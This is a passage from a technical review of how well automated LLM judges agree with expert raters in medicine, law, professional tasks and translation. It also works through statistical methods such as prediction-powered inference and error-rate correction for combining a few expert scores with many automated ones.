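However, the gap on clear cases is partly a product of the sorting. Alpha between people is 1.00 there because the researchers selected the items on which all five raters agreed. The fair comparison is with a sixth rater whose labels played no part in the sorting. If every rater were right 90% of the time on every item, all five would be right on 59% of items, and a sixth rater would match them on 90% of those. The model matched the unanimous label on 89%. Real unanimous items are probably easier than average, so a sixth person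 might well beat the model. In the contested groups, the comparison favors the model instead, because the human figure compares individuals while the model's figure compares majorities, which contain less noise.

Even with a spare rater for comparison, a good result on unanimous cases can't rule out a bias that the experts and the model share. Running the model again won't reveal such a bias either. In this dataset, Sonnet's repeated answers agreed at an alpha of 0.96, so most of its errors were systematic. An evaluator who accepts a judge based on clear cases also learns little about how it scores contested ones, which in a hospital may be the reports that most need careful reading.

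### Artefacts with more than one defensible score

Experts may disagree because an artefact fits two levels of the scale. For example, a radiologist may find both a 2 and a 3 defensible for a report with a missing measurement, but have to pick one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this a forced choice in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. They propose that raters instead give a response set, which contains every option the rater considers reasonable.

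Requiring a single score when two are defensible can lead evaluators to choose the worse automated judge. Suppose radiologists score 100 reports, and for 30 of them a 2 and a 3 are both defensible, but the radiologists always choose a 3. The first judge gives those 30 reports a 2 and scores the other 70 correctly. The second gives the 30 reports a 3, as the radiologists do, but scores 20 of the other 70 plainly wrong. The second judge matches the radiologists on 80 reports and the first on only 70, although the first never gave an indefensible score.

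Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices, however many are collected, cannot reveal which options raters found reasonable unless the form has an answer for every combination of options, such as "maybe" alongside "yes" and "no". More ratings do help in other ways. In their simulations, decisions based on one rating per item differed from those of the whole population of raters on 30% of items. Moving from one rating to three improved the choice of judge more than any other change they tested.

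Guerdan and colleagues evaluate automated judges by the decisions that follow from their scores. Decision consistency is the share of items that the judge and the raters place on the same side of a cut-off, and estimation bias is the difference between the shares that they place above it. In a case study, five language models rated whether online comments were toxic. The existing human data did not record every label that a rater would accept, so Guerdan and colleagues assumed that some fraction of the raters who had not called a comment toxic would also have accepted that label. With a fraction of up to 20%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which most often matched the majority of raters, also had the highest decision consistency. At 30%, its decision consistency was 0.55, compared with 0.84 for Mistral Small.

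The case study shows that the choice of judge can depend on how people handle ambiguous items. Because nobody measured the fraction, it does not show that this happened here. A higher fraction also reduces the share of raters who must have chosen a toxic label for a comment to count as toxic, from half at 0% to less than a third at 30%, which favours a stricter judge.

Response sets can also make a judge look better than it is. If radiologists mark 2 and 3 for some reports and 3 and 4 for most others, a judge that always answers 3 will almost always be counted as correct. Evaluators who collect response sets should report how many levels the experts marked per artefact and check decision consistency at the cut-off they plan to use. If experts mark two or more levels for half the reports, evaluators should fix the rubric before testing a judge against it.

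## What comparisons of automated and expert scores have found

On some tasks an automated judge agrees with experts about as well as another expert would, but on others its scores differ greatly from theirs. The largest body of evidence comes from medicine. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) presents GRAND-ROUNDS, a collection of 9,217 scores that 11 physicians gave to written answers from 160 clinicians and nine AI models. The answers come from seven studies of how well AI systems diagnose and treat patients. Eight language models then scored the answers on five tasks, using only the published rubric.

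### Physicians and judges on five medical tasks

The table compares three commercial models with PrecepTron, a small judge model that Buckley and colleagues trained on physicians' scores. Each percentage is the rate of agreement with physicians, and the number in brackets is quadratic kappa.

| Task | Between physicians | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | PrecepTron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
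| Diagnoses in published hospital cases | 92% (0.68) | 74% (0.56) | 83% (0.62) | 87% (0.65) | 92% (0.71) |
| Diagnostic reasoning | 67% (0.92) | 28% (0.48) | 68% (0.80) | 30% (0.54) | 61% (0.80) |
| Treatment decisions | 95% (0.90) | 84% (0.88) | 80% (0.88) | 71% (0.86) | 80% (0.78) |
| Consultation notes | 77% (0.83) | 82% (0.81) | 78% (0.71) | 75% (0.58) | 81% (0.80) |
| Diagnoses in an emergency department | 88% (0.66) | 91% (0.77) | 86% (0.73) | 87% (0.72) | 91% (0.60) |

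On the two diagnosis tasks, which are scored 0, 2, 3, 4 or 5, scores within one point of each other count as agreement. On the other tasks, scores may differ by up to 10% of the scale. These tolerances make high agreement percentages easy to reach. On the published hospital cases, the physicians' mean score was 4.4 out of 5, so if their final scores were whole levels, at most about a fifth can have been a 2 or a 0. A judge that gave every answer a 4 would therefore reach about 80% agreement or more, compared with Claude's 74%, but its kappa would be zero.

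On diagnostic reasoning, Gemini agreed with the physicians about as often as they agreed with each other, but GPT-5 and Claude agreed with them only 30% and 28% of the time. Much of that shortfall arose because GPT-5 and Claude scored more harshly. Physicians gave these answers 74% of the available points on average, while GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude 57%. On the 19-point rubric, GPT-5's average was nearly three points below the physicians', and a difference of two points counts as disagreement. Gemini's average matched the physicians', but its kappa was well below theirs (0.80 against 0.92).

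Severity also varied by task. Claude gave scores 17 percentage points lower than the physicians did on the published hospital cases and 4 points higher on the emergency cases, although both tasks use the same scale. A correction based on one task can therefore make scores less accurate on another.

The comparison with physicians somewhat favours the judges, because Buckley and colleagues compared each judge with the physicians' agreed or average score but compared each physician with other individual physicians.

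The 185 test answers on diagnostic reasoning also concern only four patient cases, and the 258 sets of treatment decisions concern only three. The study's confidence intervals come from resampling the answers, not the cases, so they don't reflect how much the results might change with other patients.

### A small judge trained on physicians' scores

PrecepTron is a version of Qwen3-32B, an open model that a hospital can run on a single GPU without sending patient data elsewhere. Buckley and colleagues fine-tuned the model with low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They used only 2 to 46 cases per task, though one case can have many answers. For diagnostic reasoning, they trained it on 93 scored answers to two cases.

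Training raised agreement with physicians on all five tasks, by 4 to 15 percentage points. Using the physicians' scores without training was unreliable. Putting five scored examples in the prompt lowered agreement on consultation notes from 76% to 67%, and letting software search for a better prompt lowered it on treatment decisions from 72% to 63%. The study did not test the simplest remedy, adding a constant to a judge's scores on each task. This might have achieved part of the same gain, since much of the commercial models' disagreement came from how harshly or leniently they scored.

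An automated judge can fail in ways that percentage agreement doesn't show. In one experiment, physicians gave mostly high scores, so a model trained on their scores can agree with most of them by always predicting a high one. To prevent this, Buckley and colleagues repeated the rarer low and middle scores in the training data until they were about as common as the high ones, up to five times their original number. Without this step, agreement on consultation notes fell only from 79% to 77%, but weighted kappa fell from 0.72 to 0.51. The model predicted the most common scores more often and was worse at telling good notes from bad ones.

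That drop occurred on only one of the five tasks. On the other four, kappa differed by no more than 0.02 with or without the extra step, and agreement was slightly higher without it on three. The step is still a worthwhile precaution when most scores are high. Chance in training can also affect agreement noticeably. On the consultation notes, three training runs with different random seeds had an average kappa of 0.72, but the released model, shown in the table above, reached 0.80.

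Buckley and colleagues used PrecepTron to rescore the answers from five published studies and recovered the main findings of all five. Rescoring is useful for adding new AI systems to an old comparison, but it doesn't independently confirm the findings, because PrecepTron was trained on scores from the same panels. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that if a panel scored too generously, PrecepTron's scores will also be too high.

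In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) calibrated a judge of this kind with physicians' ratings of 110 cases, then used it to score 3,040 AI-written second opinions on 190 other cases. Buckley and colleagues advise testing any judge on the task it will be used for, since success on another task doesn't carry over.

### High scores from the first words of a case

An automated judge can reproduce physicians' scores and still reward the wrong thing if the rubric does. Buckley and colleagues found this problem when they gave GPT-5 only the opening words of published hospital cases and had PrecepTron score its answers. The full cases typically run to about 1,080 words. Given 40 words or fewer, GPT-5 named the correct diagnosis in 42% of cases when it could list ten possibilities, 14% when it could list three, and 12% when it could list only one.

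GPT-5 needed even less text on the other rubrics. With 50 tokens or fewer (about 40 words), it earned at least 80% of the points on all four diagnostic-reasoning cases and four of five treatment questions. Three of the treatment questions took 10 tokens or fewer. One of those three prompts broke off mid-word, at "A 50 year-old woman with alcoholic cirrh", but the question that followed asked whether to drain fluid from her abdomen and chest, which reveals a good deal about the case.

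Some of these successes are real. GPT-5 listed Chagas disease second for a case that opens with a weak heart and a bulge at its tip, which do suggest that disease. But in three of the four diagnostic-reasoning examples that the study prints, the correct diagnosis is not among GPT-5's three suggestions. For a woman with pernicious anaemia, it suggested an underactive thyroid, iron deficiency and depression, and still got at least 80% of the points. The rubric gives points for listing candidates, arguing for and against them, and proposing next steps, so an answer can score well without the right diagnosis.

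Buckley and colleagues suspect that such rubrics reward good guesses over clinical reasoning. PrecepTron may also be scoring inaccurately. It was trained on answers to complete cases, and the study reports no physician scores for answers to truncated cases. In one example, it gave full marks for a list of heart-rhythm and thyroid problems when the patient had a hole between her oesophagus and the sac around her heart. If physicians scored a few dozen answers to truncated cases, their scores would show how much of the problem comes from the rubric and how much from PrecepTron.

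### GDPval's 66% against 71%

A generous definition of agreement also flatters the automated grader in GDPval, the test of AI on professional tasks. Experts compared an AI system's work with a professional's and decided which was better, or that the two were equally good. Patwardhan and colleagues recorded a win for the AI as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and defined agreement as

agreement = 1 − |first score − second score|

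The automated grader's agreement with an expert averaged 65.7%, and agreement between two experts averaged 70.8%. Neither figure corrects for chance. If wins, ties and losses were equally common, two graders answering at random would match on 1/3 of the comparisons and be half a point apart on 4/9, so their agreement would be 1/3 + 0.5 × 4/9 = 55.6%. Corrected for chance, the automated grader's agreement with an expert is (65.7 − 55.6) / (100 − 55.6) = 0.23, about two-thirds of the 0.34 between experts. Under the same assumption, a grader that always answered "as good as" would have an agreement of 66.7%, slightly higher than the actual grader's.

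The real outcomes were not evenly spread. The paper gives win rates of 12.5% for GPT-4o, 29.1% for o4-mini, 35.2% for o3 and 39.0% for GPT-5, while Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. Its text doesn't state how many comparisons were ties, so the exact chance level depends on an assumption:

| Assumed outcomes | Agreement by chance | Automated grader, corrected | Experts, corrected |
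|---|---|---|---|
| Wins, ties and losses equally common | 55.6% | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Published rates for these five models, no ties | 58.8% | 0.17 | 0.29 |

With no ties, a grader that always preferred the professional's work would reach 67% agreement, again more than the actual grader did. Ties could change these figures considerably. For Claude alone, chance agreement could range from 50% if there were no ties to 75% if there were no wins.

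Patwardhan and colleagues found that agreement was highest for the weakest models, which they attributed to weak work being easier to recognise. Chance could produce the same pattern. If two graders each rejected a random 87.5% of GPT-4o's work, they would agree on about 78% of it.

Weighted kappa and ordinal alpha are suited to ordinal scores, so the paper's reason for calling Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha less directly applicable holds only for the unweighted versions. On a three-level scale, the paper's measure of one minus the distance gives the same credit as linear weights, so it is linearly weighted kappa without the chance correction.

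The experts' verdicts were not very stable either. When other specialists reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they preferred GPT-5's work in 23% of their ratings. Patwardhan and colleagues don't treat the automated grader as a full substitute for experts, and they excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks because the grader could not score them reliably.

### Five ways of prompting a judge

Elaborate prompts did not make judges more accurate in the tests by Dev and colleagues. They tried five methods on school essays, AI responses to harmful requests, answers to biology questions, and records of AI agents ordering DNA online. The table gives GPT-4.1's average distance from the expert score, as a percentage of the scale:

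| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rubric in a single prompt | 13.4 | 9.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| A rubric that a model has rewritten in more detail | 13.1 | 43.6 | 12.9 | 13.3 |
| Weighted sub-criteria | 13.6 | 23.5 | | |
| One required element at a time | | | 14.4 | 8.6 |
| A prompt tuned by software on synthetic examples | 20.2 | 46.9 | 12.2 | 18.8 |
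| Laypeople | 15.9 | | 18.7 | |

The single prompt was best or nearly best everywhere. But checking one element at a time helped smaller models on the biology answers, perhaps because small models process long lists less reliably. It reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5%.

The report's main result is that the single prompt reduces error by 9 to 25 percentage points. The baselines, Prometheus and GPT-4.1 nano, also used a single prompt with the rubric, so the reduction measures the advantage of larger or newer models, not of a prompting method.

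An average error can also hide the fact that a judge's scores no longer depend on the work. With the software-tuned prompt, four models had the same error on the DNA orders, 18.8%, which would happen if the prompt led all of them to give nearly every record the same score. A table of the scores would show whether they did.

GPT-4.1 did slightly better than laypeople. Its error on the essays was 3 points lower than that of three administrative assistants, a statistically significant difference. On the biology answers, its error was 1.5 points lower than that of three research assistants with little biology training, which was not significant. Dev and colleagues did not compare the judges with individual experts, so the results can't show whether a judge could replace an expert. They also left out reasoning models, and all the models they tested are now old.

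### German law exams

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison, using solutions to German law cases written by people, by people working with AI, and by AI alone. Five reviewers graded 45 of these solutions on a 100-point rubric without knowing who had written them, and each solution received three reviews. Scores from the main automated judge, GPT-5.4-mini, correlated at 0.76 with the reviewers' average and were neither higher nor lower than theirs on average. Its agreement with the reviewers on pass or fail had a kappa of 0.60.

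The judge agrees with the reviewers' average about as well as another reviewer would. The reviewers' averages have a reliability of 0.84. If that figure is for averages of three reviews, a single review has a reliability of about 0.64, and a fourth reviewer would correlate at about 0.73 with the average of the other three. The highest and lowest of the three reviews were 23.9 points apart on average, so a fourth reviewer would typically be about 13 points from the average of the three, compared with 10.8 points for the judge.

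The judge agreed less with the reviewers on solutions that AI wrote alone, which matter most when evaluating AI. The correlation for these was only 0.64. Nagl and colleagues also applied the alternative annotator test. The judge passed it on solutions that people had written or helped to write, but failed it on the AI-written ones. The other five judges in the study also did worse on the AI-written solutions.

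This drop may be partly due to the small sample. Only 15 of the solutions were by AI alone, and each reviewer had graded about nine of them. The test requires a statistically significant win, so a judge as good as the reviewers could easily fail it with so few solutions. The 0.64 is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.9.

### Older metrics and tiny samples

Translation has the longest record of testing automated metrics, because the WMT competition tests them every year. *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022) compared metrics with professional translators' error marks. BLEU, which measures word overlap, matched the translators' ranking for 71% of 274 pairs of systems. The best metric, a model trained on earlier human scores, matched it for 85%, compared with 50% expected by chance. These results are for whole systems, in a field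 where references are relatively easy to write.

Word-overlap metrics can match expert scores well on formulaic text. In the German law study, METEOR, another overlap metric, correlated at about 0.72 with the reviewers' average, close to the judge's 0.76. German students learn to write case solutions in a fixed order, so a good solution shares many phrases with the reference. The paper compares most other text metrics only with the judge's scores, so those correlations don't establish how accurate the metrics are.

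MedHELM, a medical benchmark by Bedi and colleagues (2025), reports an intraclass correlation of 0.47 between a panel of language models and clinicians, compared with 0.43 between clinicians. BERTScore, which can fail to detect a missing "no", reached 0.44 in the same comparison, so exceeding the agreement between clinicians was evidently not a demanding test there.

Some recent studies compare average scores for so few systems that chance could produce almost any result. Balsamski, Kanclerz and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Versus Metric-Based Evaluation*, had experts score five AI systems' answers to 113 questions about applying to a Polish university. They concluded that an automated judge was closer to the experts than ROUGE or BERTScore because its average was nearest to the experts' average for three of the five systems. But these averages are on different scales. The experts' lowest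 score was 1 out of 5, so a system that failed every question would still get 20%, while the automated scores start at 0.

All three metrics gave their highest average to a system based on GPT-4o, which the experts ranked fourth. The system had answered "I don't know" to 62 of the questions. The judge scored fluency and coherence as well as relevance, which may be why those answers lowered the system's score so little.

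Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, compared five models' interpretations of remarks from interviews with teachers. An LLM judge's ranking of the models correlated at 0.60 with the human ranking (p = 0.28). Han and colleagues conclude that LLM judges are suitable for eliminating weak models, because both rankings had the same two models at the bottom. Two random rankings of five models would share the same bottom two 10% of the time.

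They also single out the judge's coherence score as the most useful because it had the highest correlation with people's overall ratings (0.67). Yet the judge gave the top coherence score to 59 of the 60 responses that people rated. Four of the five models had average coherence scores between 4.99 and 5.00, so differences of less than 0.01 determined their order.

The number of data points behind these correlations explains much of the uncertainty:

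| Study | What it compared | Correlation | Data points | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagl and colleagues | Judge and reviewers' average | 0.76 | 45 solutions | 0.60 to 0.86 |
| Nagl and colleagues | METEOR and reviewers' average | 0.72 | 45 solutions | 0.54 to 0.84 |
| Nagl and colleagues | ROUGE and judge, system averages | 0.88 | 12 systems | 0.62 to 0.97 |
| Han and colleagues | Judge and people, model averages | 0.60 | 5 models | −0.60 to 0.97 |
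| Balsamski and colleagues | Judge and experts, system averages | 0.48 (calculated from their averages) | 5 systems | −0.70 to 0.96 |

### Lenient judges

An automated judge's scores can also be consistently too generous. Afrasyab (2026) found signs of this in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, which used conversations from HealthBench. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message, had four AI models reply, and asked four automated judges whether each reply dealt appropriately with the missing information. Two independent clinicians judged 50 of the 200 replies without knowing which model had written them.

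The four judges approved between 66% and 84% of these replies, while one clinician approved 52% and the other 70%. All four judges were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician. Compared with the other clinician, only GPT-5.5 was significantly more lenient, and Grok 4.3 was slightly stricter. The two clinicians' approval rates were as far apart as those of the most and least lenient judges, so the size of the judges' bias depends heavily on which clinician they are compared with.

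Adding judges did not solve the problem, probably because they all made the same mistakes. All four judges approved 31 of the replies, but the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of those and the other clinician about a sixth.

The deletions were crude, which weakens the evidence. Of the 33 shortened messages behind the 50 replies, 24 broke off in the middle of a word and 14 could still be answered. But the gap did not come from those flawed messages alone. It was larger, at 29 points instead of 21, on the 28 replies where Afrasyab judged that important clinical information really was missing. (These gaps are relative to the majority of the two clinicians and Afrasyab, who is also a physician.)

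Automated judges are not always more lenient than experts. The commercial judges in GRAND-ROUNDS were stricter than physicians on the published hospital cases, and the judge in the German law study was neither lenient nor strict on average.

### Repeated runs

Some models used as judges give different verdicts when they assess the same work again. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open models three times each with identical prompts and settings. When the models decided whether a summary was consistent with its source, Krippendorff's alpha across the runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. When they chose the better of two chatbot conversations, the values fell to 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56. Qwen 3, the most consistent of the three, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61% of these comparisons.

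Making a judge repeatable doesn't make it more accurate. When Haldar and Hockenmaier turned off the random sampling that causes variation between runs, the models' accuracy on the summaries fell by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points compared with a single ordinary run. Taking the majority of three runs raised it by 1.2 to 2.5 points. An evaluator who can run the judge three times would therefore do better to keep the random sampling and use the majority result.

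These were fairly small models from 2024 and 2025, and Claude 3 Sonnet was far more consistent in the study by Elangovan and colleagues. Evaluators can measure their own judge's consistency without expert scores, so they have little reason not to report it.

### Do judges favour their own output?

A judge may score its own output highly because it is lenient or because the output is good. Separating these explanations requires other judges' scores for the same output and the judge's own scores for other systems, and Afrasyab had both. GPT-5.5 approved 86% of its own replies, while the other three judges approved 70% of them. GPT-5.5 was also the most lenient judge of other models' replies, and subtracting that leniency left an excess of 11 percentage points in its approval of its own replies. The excess was also 11 points for Gemini, 4 for Grok and −2 for Claude.

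Across all four judges, the preference was just significant (p = 0.04). The test compares the real pairing of judges and models with all 24 possible pairings, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/24, or about 0.04. The estimate for GPT-5.5 alone was compatible with no preference. Still, GPT-5.5 ranked second of the four models when it was the only judge and third when the whole panel judged.

Other results on self-preference are mixed. Buckley and colleagues found no systematic self-preference in Claude, Gemini or GPT-5 on four of their medical tasks. Pombal and colleagues, cited by Afrasyab, found that self-preference persisted even with objective rubric criteria and could shift scores on HealthBench-style tests by several points. GDPval's automated grader, based on GPT-5, agreed less with experts when it scored work by capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to self-preference,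 but low agreement alone doesn't show that the grader's errors favoured OpenAI.

Nagl and colleagues argue that any such effect in their study must be limited, partly because judges from different providers ranked the 12 AI systems in nearly the same order (rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.97 with the main judge). But a judge can add several points to its own system's score without changing the ranking if the next system is far enough ahead.

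Excluding each judge's scores for its own provider's systems removes the preference for those systems, but each system is then scored by a different panel, and some panels are stricter than others. Using a judge from a provider with no system in the comparison avoids both problems.

### Where judges match experts

Automated judges agree most closely with experts when someone has already established what a good answer contains. In the emergency cases, the main question was whether a list of suggestions included the correct diagnosis, and all three commercial judges agreed with the physicians' final scores about as well as individual physicians agreed with each other. In the law exams, the judge agreed most with the reviewers on whether a solution identified the legal issues and reached the right result, and least on terminology and formal correctness.

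Automated judges do worse when scoring requires inferring what a speaker implied. Han and colleagues examined the interview responses on which their judge's scores differed most from people's. One speaker had said "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", and a model interpreted this as astonishment. People gave the interpretation 4.89 out of 5, but the judge gave it a 2 for faithfulness because the speaker had not explicitly expressed astonishment. In other cases, the judge gave full marks to responses that stayed close to the speaker's topic but explained nothing.

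Automated judges are also weak on work that requires specialist knowledge. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach* (Szymanski and colleagues, 2025), dietitians, clinical psychologists and language models chose the better of two AI answers. The models' choices matched the experts' overall preference 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health. Guessing between two answers would give 50% agreement, so the chance-corrected figures are only 0.36 and 0.28.

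The weakest results come from judging research ideas, where even experts have no answer to check against. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between 40% and 60% in 19 of 20 attempts, so the best model was barely distinguishable from chance.

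## Combining a few expert scores with many automated ones

An automated judge that is too unreliable to replace experts can still make an estimate based on a few expert scores more precise. Suppose a hospital wants to know the average score a radiologist would give an AI system's reports. It has 2,000 reports but can pay for only 100 expert readings. It picks 100 reports at random for the radiologist, has the judge score all 2,000, and uses the 100 reports with both scores to correct for the judge's average error on the other 1,900.

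Say the radiologist's average is 2.90, and the judge's average is 3.15 on the same 100 reports and 3.04 on the rest. The judge scores 0.25 too high, so the corrected average for the rest is 3.04 − 0.25 = 2.79. Equivalently, the judge rated the sampled reports 0.11 higher than the others, which suggests that the sample was slightly better than usual and that 2.90 is a little too high. In general,

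estimate = expert average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on the rest − judge's average on the sample)

With λ = 1 this gives 2.79, and with λ = 0 it doesn't use the judge's scores. The hospital chose the sample at random, so the judge's two averages differ only by chance, and the part in brackets is zero on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any fixed λ, however bad the judge is. If the judge always scores one level too high, the extra level cancels out.

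The radiologist should not see the judge's scores, because they can pull her own scores towards them and make the judge's error look smaller than it is. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges this pull in its human labels, which were collected on a form that displayed the judge's verdict. The method also can't correct the radiologist's scores, so if she is strict, the estimate will be strict too.

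### From control variates to prediction-powered inference

Statisticians call the judge's score a control variate, a cheap quantity that varies together with the expensive one. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, brought the technique to the evaluation of AI writing. With n expert scores, N further automated scores, expert variance σ², judge variance v and covariance c between the two, the variance of the estimate is

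σ²/n + λ²v(1/n + 1/N) − 2λc/n

This is smallest when λ = c / (v(1 + n/N)). Substituting that value gives

variance = (σ²/n) × (1 − ρ² × N/(n + N))

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's and the expert's scores for the same artefact. Since n expert scores alone have a variance of σ²/n, the combined estimate is as precise as n / (1 − ρ² × N/(n + N)) expert scores. With n = 100 and N = 1,900, the fraction N/(n + N) is 0.95, and a correlation of 0.8 gives 100 / (1 − 0.64 × 0.95) = 255.

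| Correlation | Expert scores it is worth, λ = 1 | Best λ | Best λ, unlimited automated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 80 | 118 | 119 |
| 0.6 | 117 | 152 | 156 |
| 0.8 | 221 | 255 | 278 |
| 0.9 | 396 | 434 | 526 |

The column for λ = 1 assumes that both sets of scores have the same spread. In the hospital's case, with a correlation of 0.8, the best λ is about 0.80 and the estimate is 2.81. Its 95% interval is ±0.12, compared with ±0.18 for the 100 expert scores alone. At GDPval's price of $86 per expert review, the 155 readings saved would have cost about $13,300.

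The correlation has to hold within one system's output. A metric that ranks whole systems well but doesn't separate one system's good reports from its bad ones doesn't reduce the amount of expert scoring needed. Error in the expert scores also limits the correlation. If the scores come from a single radiologist with a reliability of 0.71, the correlation can't exceed 0.84 unless the judge's errors correlate with hers, so 434 can't be reached in that case.

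Chaganty and colleagues collected 10,000 judgements from crowd workers on summaries and answers to questions, and found that the method reduced the cost by only 7% to 13% with the metrics of 2018. Noisy human scores were part of the reason. Because the correction relies on those scores, even a metric that perfectly predicted the average human judgement would have made each judgement only as informative as 2.4 to 7.3 judgements used without the metric.

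*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) turned the idea into a general method that also covers quantiles and regression coefficients. Its confidence intervals need no assumptions about how the automated predictions were made. For an average, the original version sets λ to 1, which can give a less precise estimate than ignoring the judge, as the first row of the table shows. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) estimates the best λ from the data, so in large samples the result is never less precise than the expert scores alone.

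All of this requires a judge that was not tuned on the same 100 expert scores. A judge fitted to those scores will match them better than it would match expert scores for the rest of the work, so its measured error will be too small. The hospital could tune on half the scores and correct with the other half. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) instead rotates which scores are used for each step, so that every score helps to train some models and correct others. This gave narrower and more stable confidence intervals than a single split.

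### Estimating the share at each level

An average of level numbers depends on the numbering, but the same correction works for shares. For each level, the hospital counts how many reports score at that level or above:

| | Radiologist, 100 reports | Judge, same 100 | Judge, other 1,900 | Corrected share (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2 or higher** | 90% | 95% | 93% | 88% |
| **3 or higher** | 70% | 80% | 76% | 66% |
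| **4** | 30% | 40% | 35% | 25% |

Subtracting neighbouring rows gives 12% unusable, 22% needing major work, 41% needing minor work and 25% usable as they stand.

The judge's score can be on a different scale, such as a checklist total or a word-overlap score, because only its correlation with the expert's decision at each cut-off matters. That correlation, and therefore the best λ, can differ between rows. If it is 0.6 for whether a report is unusable, the interval around the share of unusable reports is about ±5 percentage points, compared with ±6 using expert scores alone. Rare levels remain hard to estimate, and separately tuned rows can contradict each other, for example by putting more reports at 3 or higher than at 2 or higher. Using one λ for all rows, or merging a rare level with its neighbour, makes such contradictions less likely.

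### Correcting with known error rates

An older method comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for screening tests. It treats the judge as a test for acceptable reports. Sensitivity is the share of acceptable reports that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of unacceptable ones that it rejects. If the judge accepts a share p of all reports, then

true share = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

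With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the judge accepts 48% of reports when 30% are acceptable, 66% when 60% are, and 84% when 90% are. The judge therefore makes bad systems look better than they are and good ones look worse. When it accepts 66% of reports, the formula estimates that (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 60% are acceptable.

The correction matters most when the thing being counted is rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier to find similar pairs among 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers. On 164 pairs that people had also checked, the classifier had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. If it called 5% of all the pairs similar, the corrected share would be 2.1%, because most of the flagged pairs would be false alarms.

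*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the formula for automated judges and supplies a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both error rates. The formula's main advantage is that the expert-scored reports don't have to be a random sample of the new ones. A hospital could estimate the error rates on a set with extra bad reports and apply them to a better system, provided the judge's error rates on good reports and on bad reports are the same in both sets. Prediction-powered inference would give a biased estimate in this case.

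However, the formula is often less precise. Lee and colleagues work out when it beats using the same number of expert verdicts directly on the new reports. For a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad reports, their condition requires an accuracy above about 85%, even with unlimited automated verdicts. At 90% accuracy, the judge helps only if between 17% and 83% of the reports are acceptable. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers, and none met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on an easier benchmark.

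Longer scales need a full table showing, for each level the expert gives, how often the judge gives every level. Lee and colleagues simulated a six-level scale with 200 calibration items. The judge's uncorrected scores put 156.5 of 1,000 papers at "accept" when the true number was 200, and the correction raised this to 195. At "weak reject", where the true number was 300, the uncorrected count was about 22 too high and the corrected count was about 20 too low. A six-level scale requires estimating 30 rates, some from about ten items.

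Impossible results are a sign that the correction has failed. On one dataset, *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three labels for estimating specificity, and three of its four corrected rates fell below zero. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected accuracies exceeded 100%. For 28 of them, the whole confidence interval was above 100%, so sampling noise doesn't explain those results. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge flagged no defects in a batch where human review confirmed 23, and the formula can't recover defects from a count of zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead includes the error rates in a constrained maximum-likelihood fit and can let them vary between groups of outputs.

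### When error rates differ between systems

Estimating the automated judge's error rates once and reusing them for every system saves expert time, but it can produce a wrong comparison. Suppose 70% of system X's reports are acceptable and 60% of system Y's. The judge passes 90% of the acceptable reports from either system. It also passes 30% of X's unacceptable reports and 50% of Y's, because Y's are better written. In total, it passes 72% of X's reports and 74% of Y's. Correcting both totals with the error rates from X gives 70% for X, which is right, and 73% for Y, which is 13 points too high.

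The correction has increased the wrong system's lead. This happens because, when both systems are assigned the same error rates, the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by sensitivity + specificity − 1 (Youden's J). As long as J is positive, the correction cannot change which system is ahead. It can only widen the gap, and it widens it more when the judge is weaker.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. Two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions with known answers. In mathematics, the judge Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.64 for one model's answers and 0.67 for the other's. In biology, its J was only 0.18 for Gemma 3 and 0.53 for Qwen. When the same error rates were used for both models, the estimated difference in one biology comparison was confidently negative, although the true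 difference was positive.

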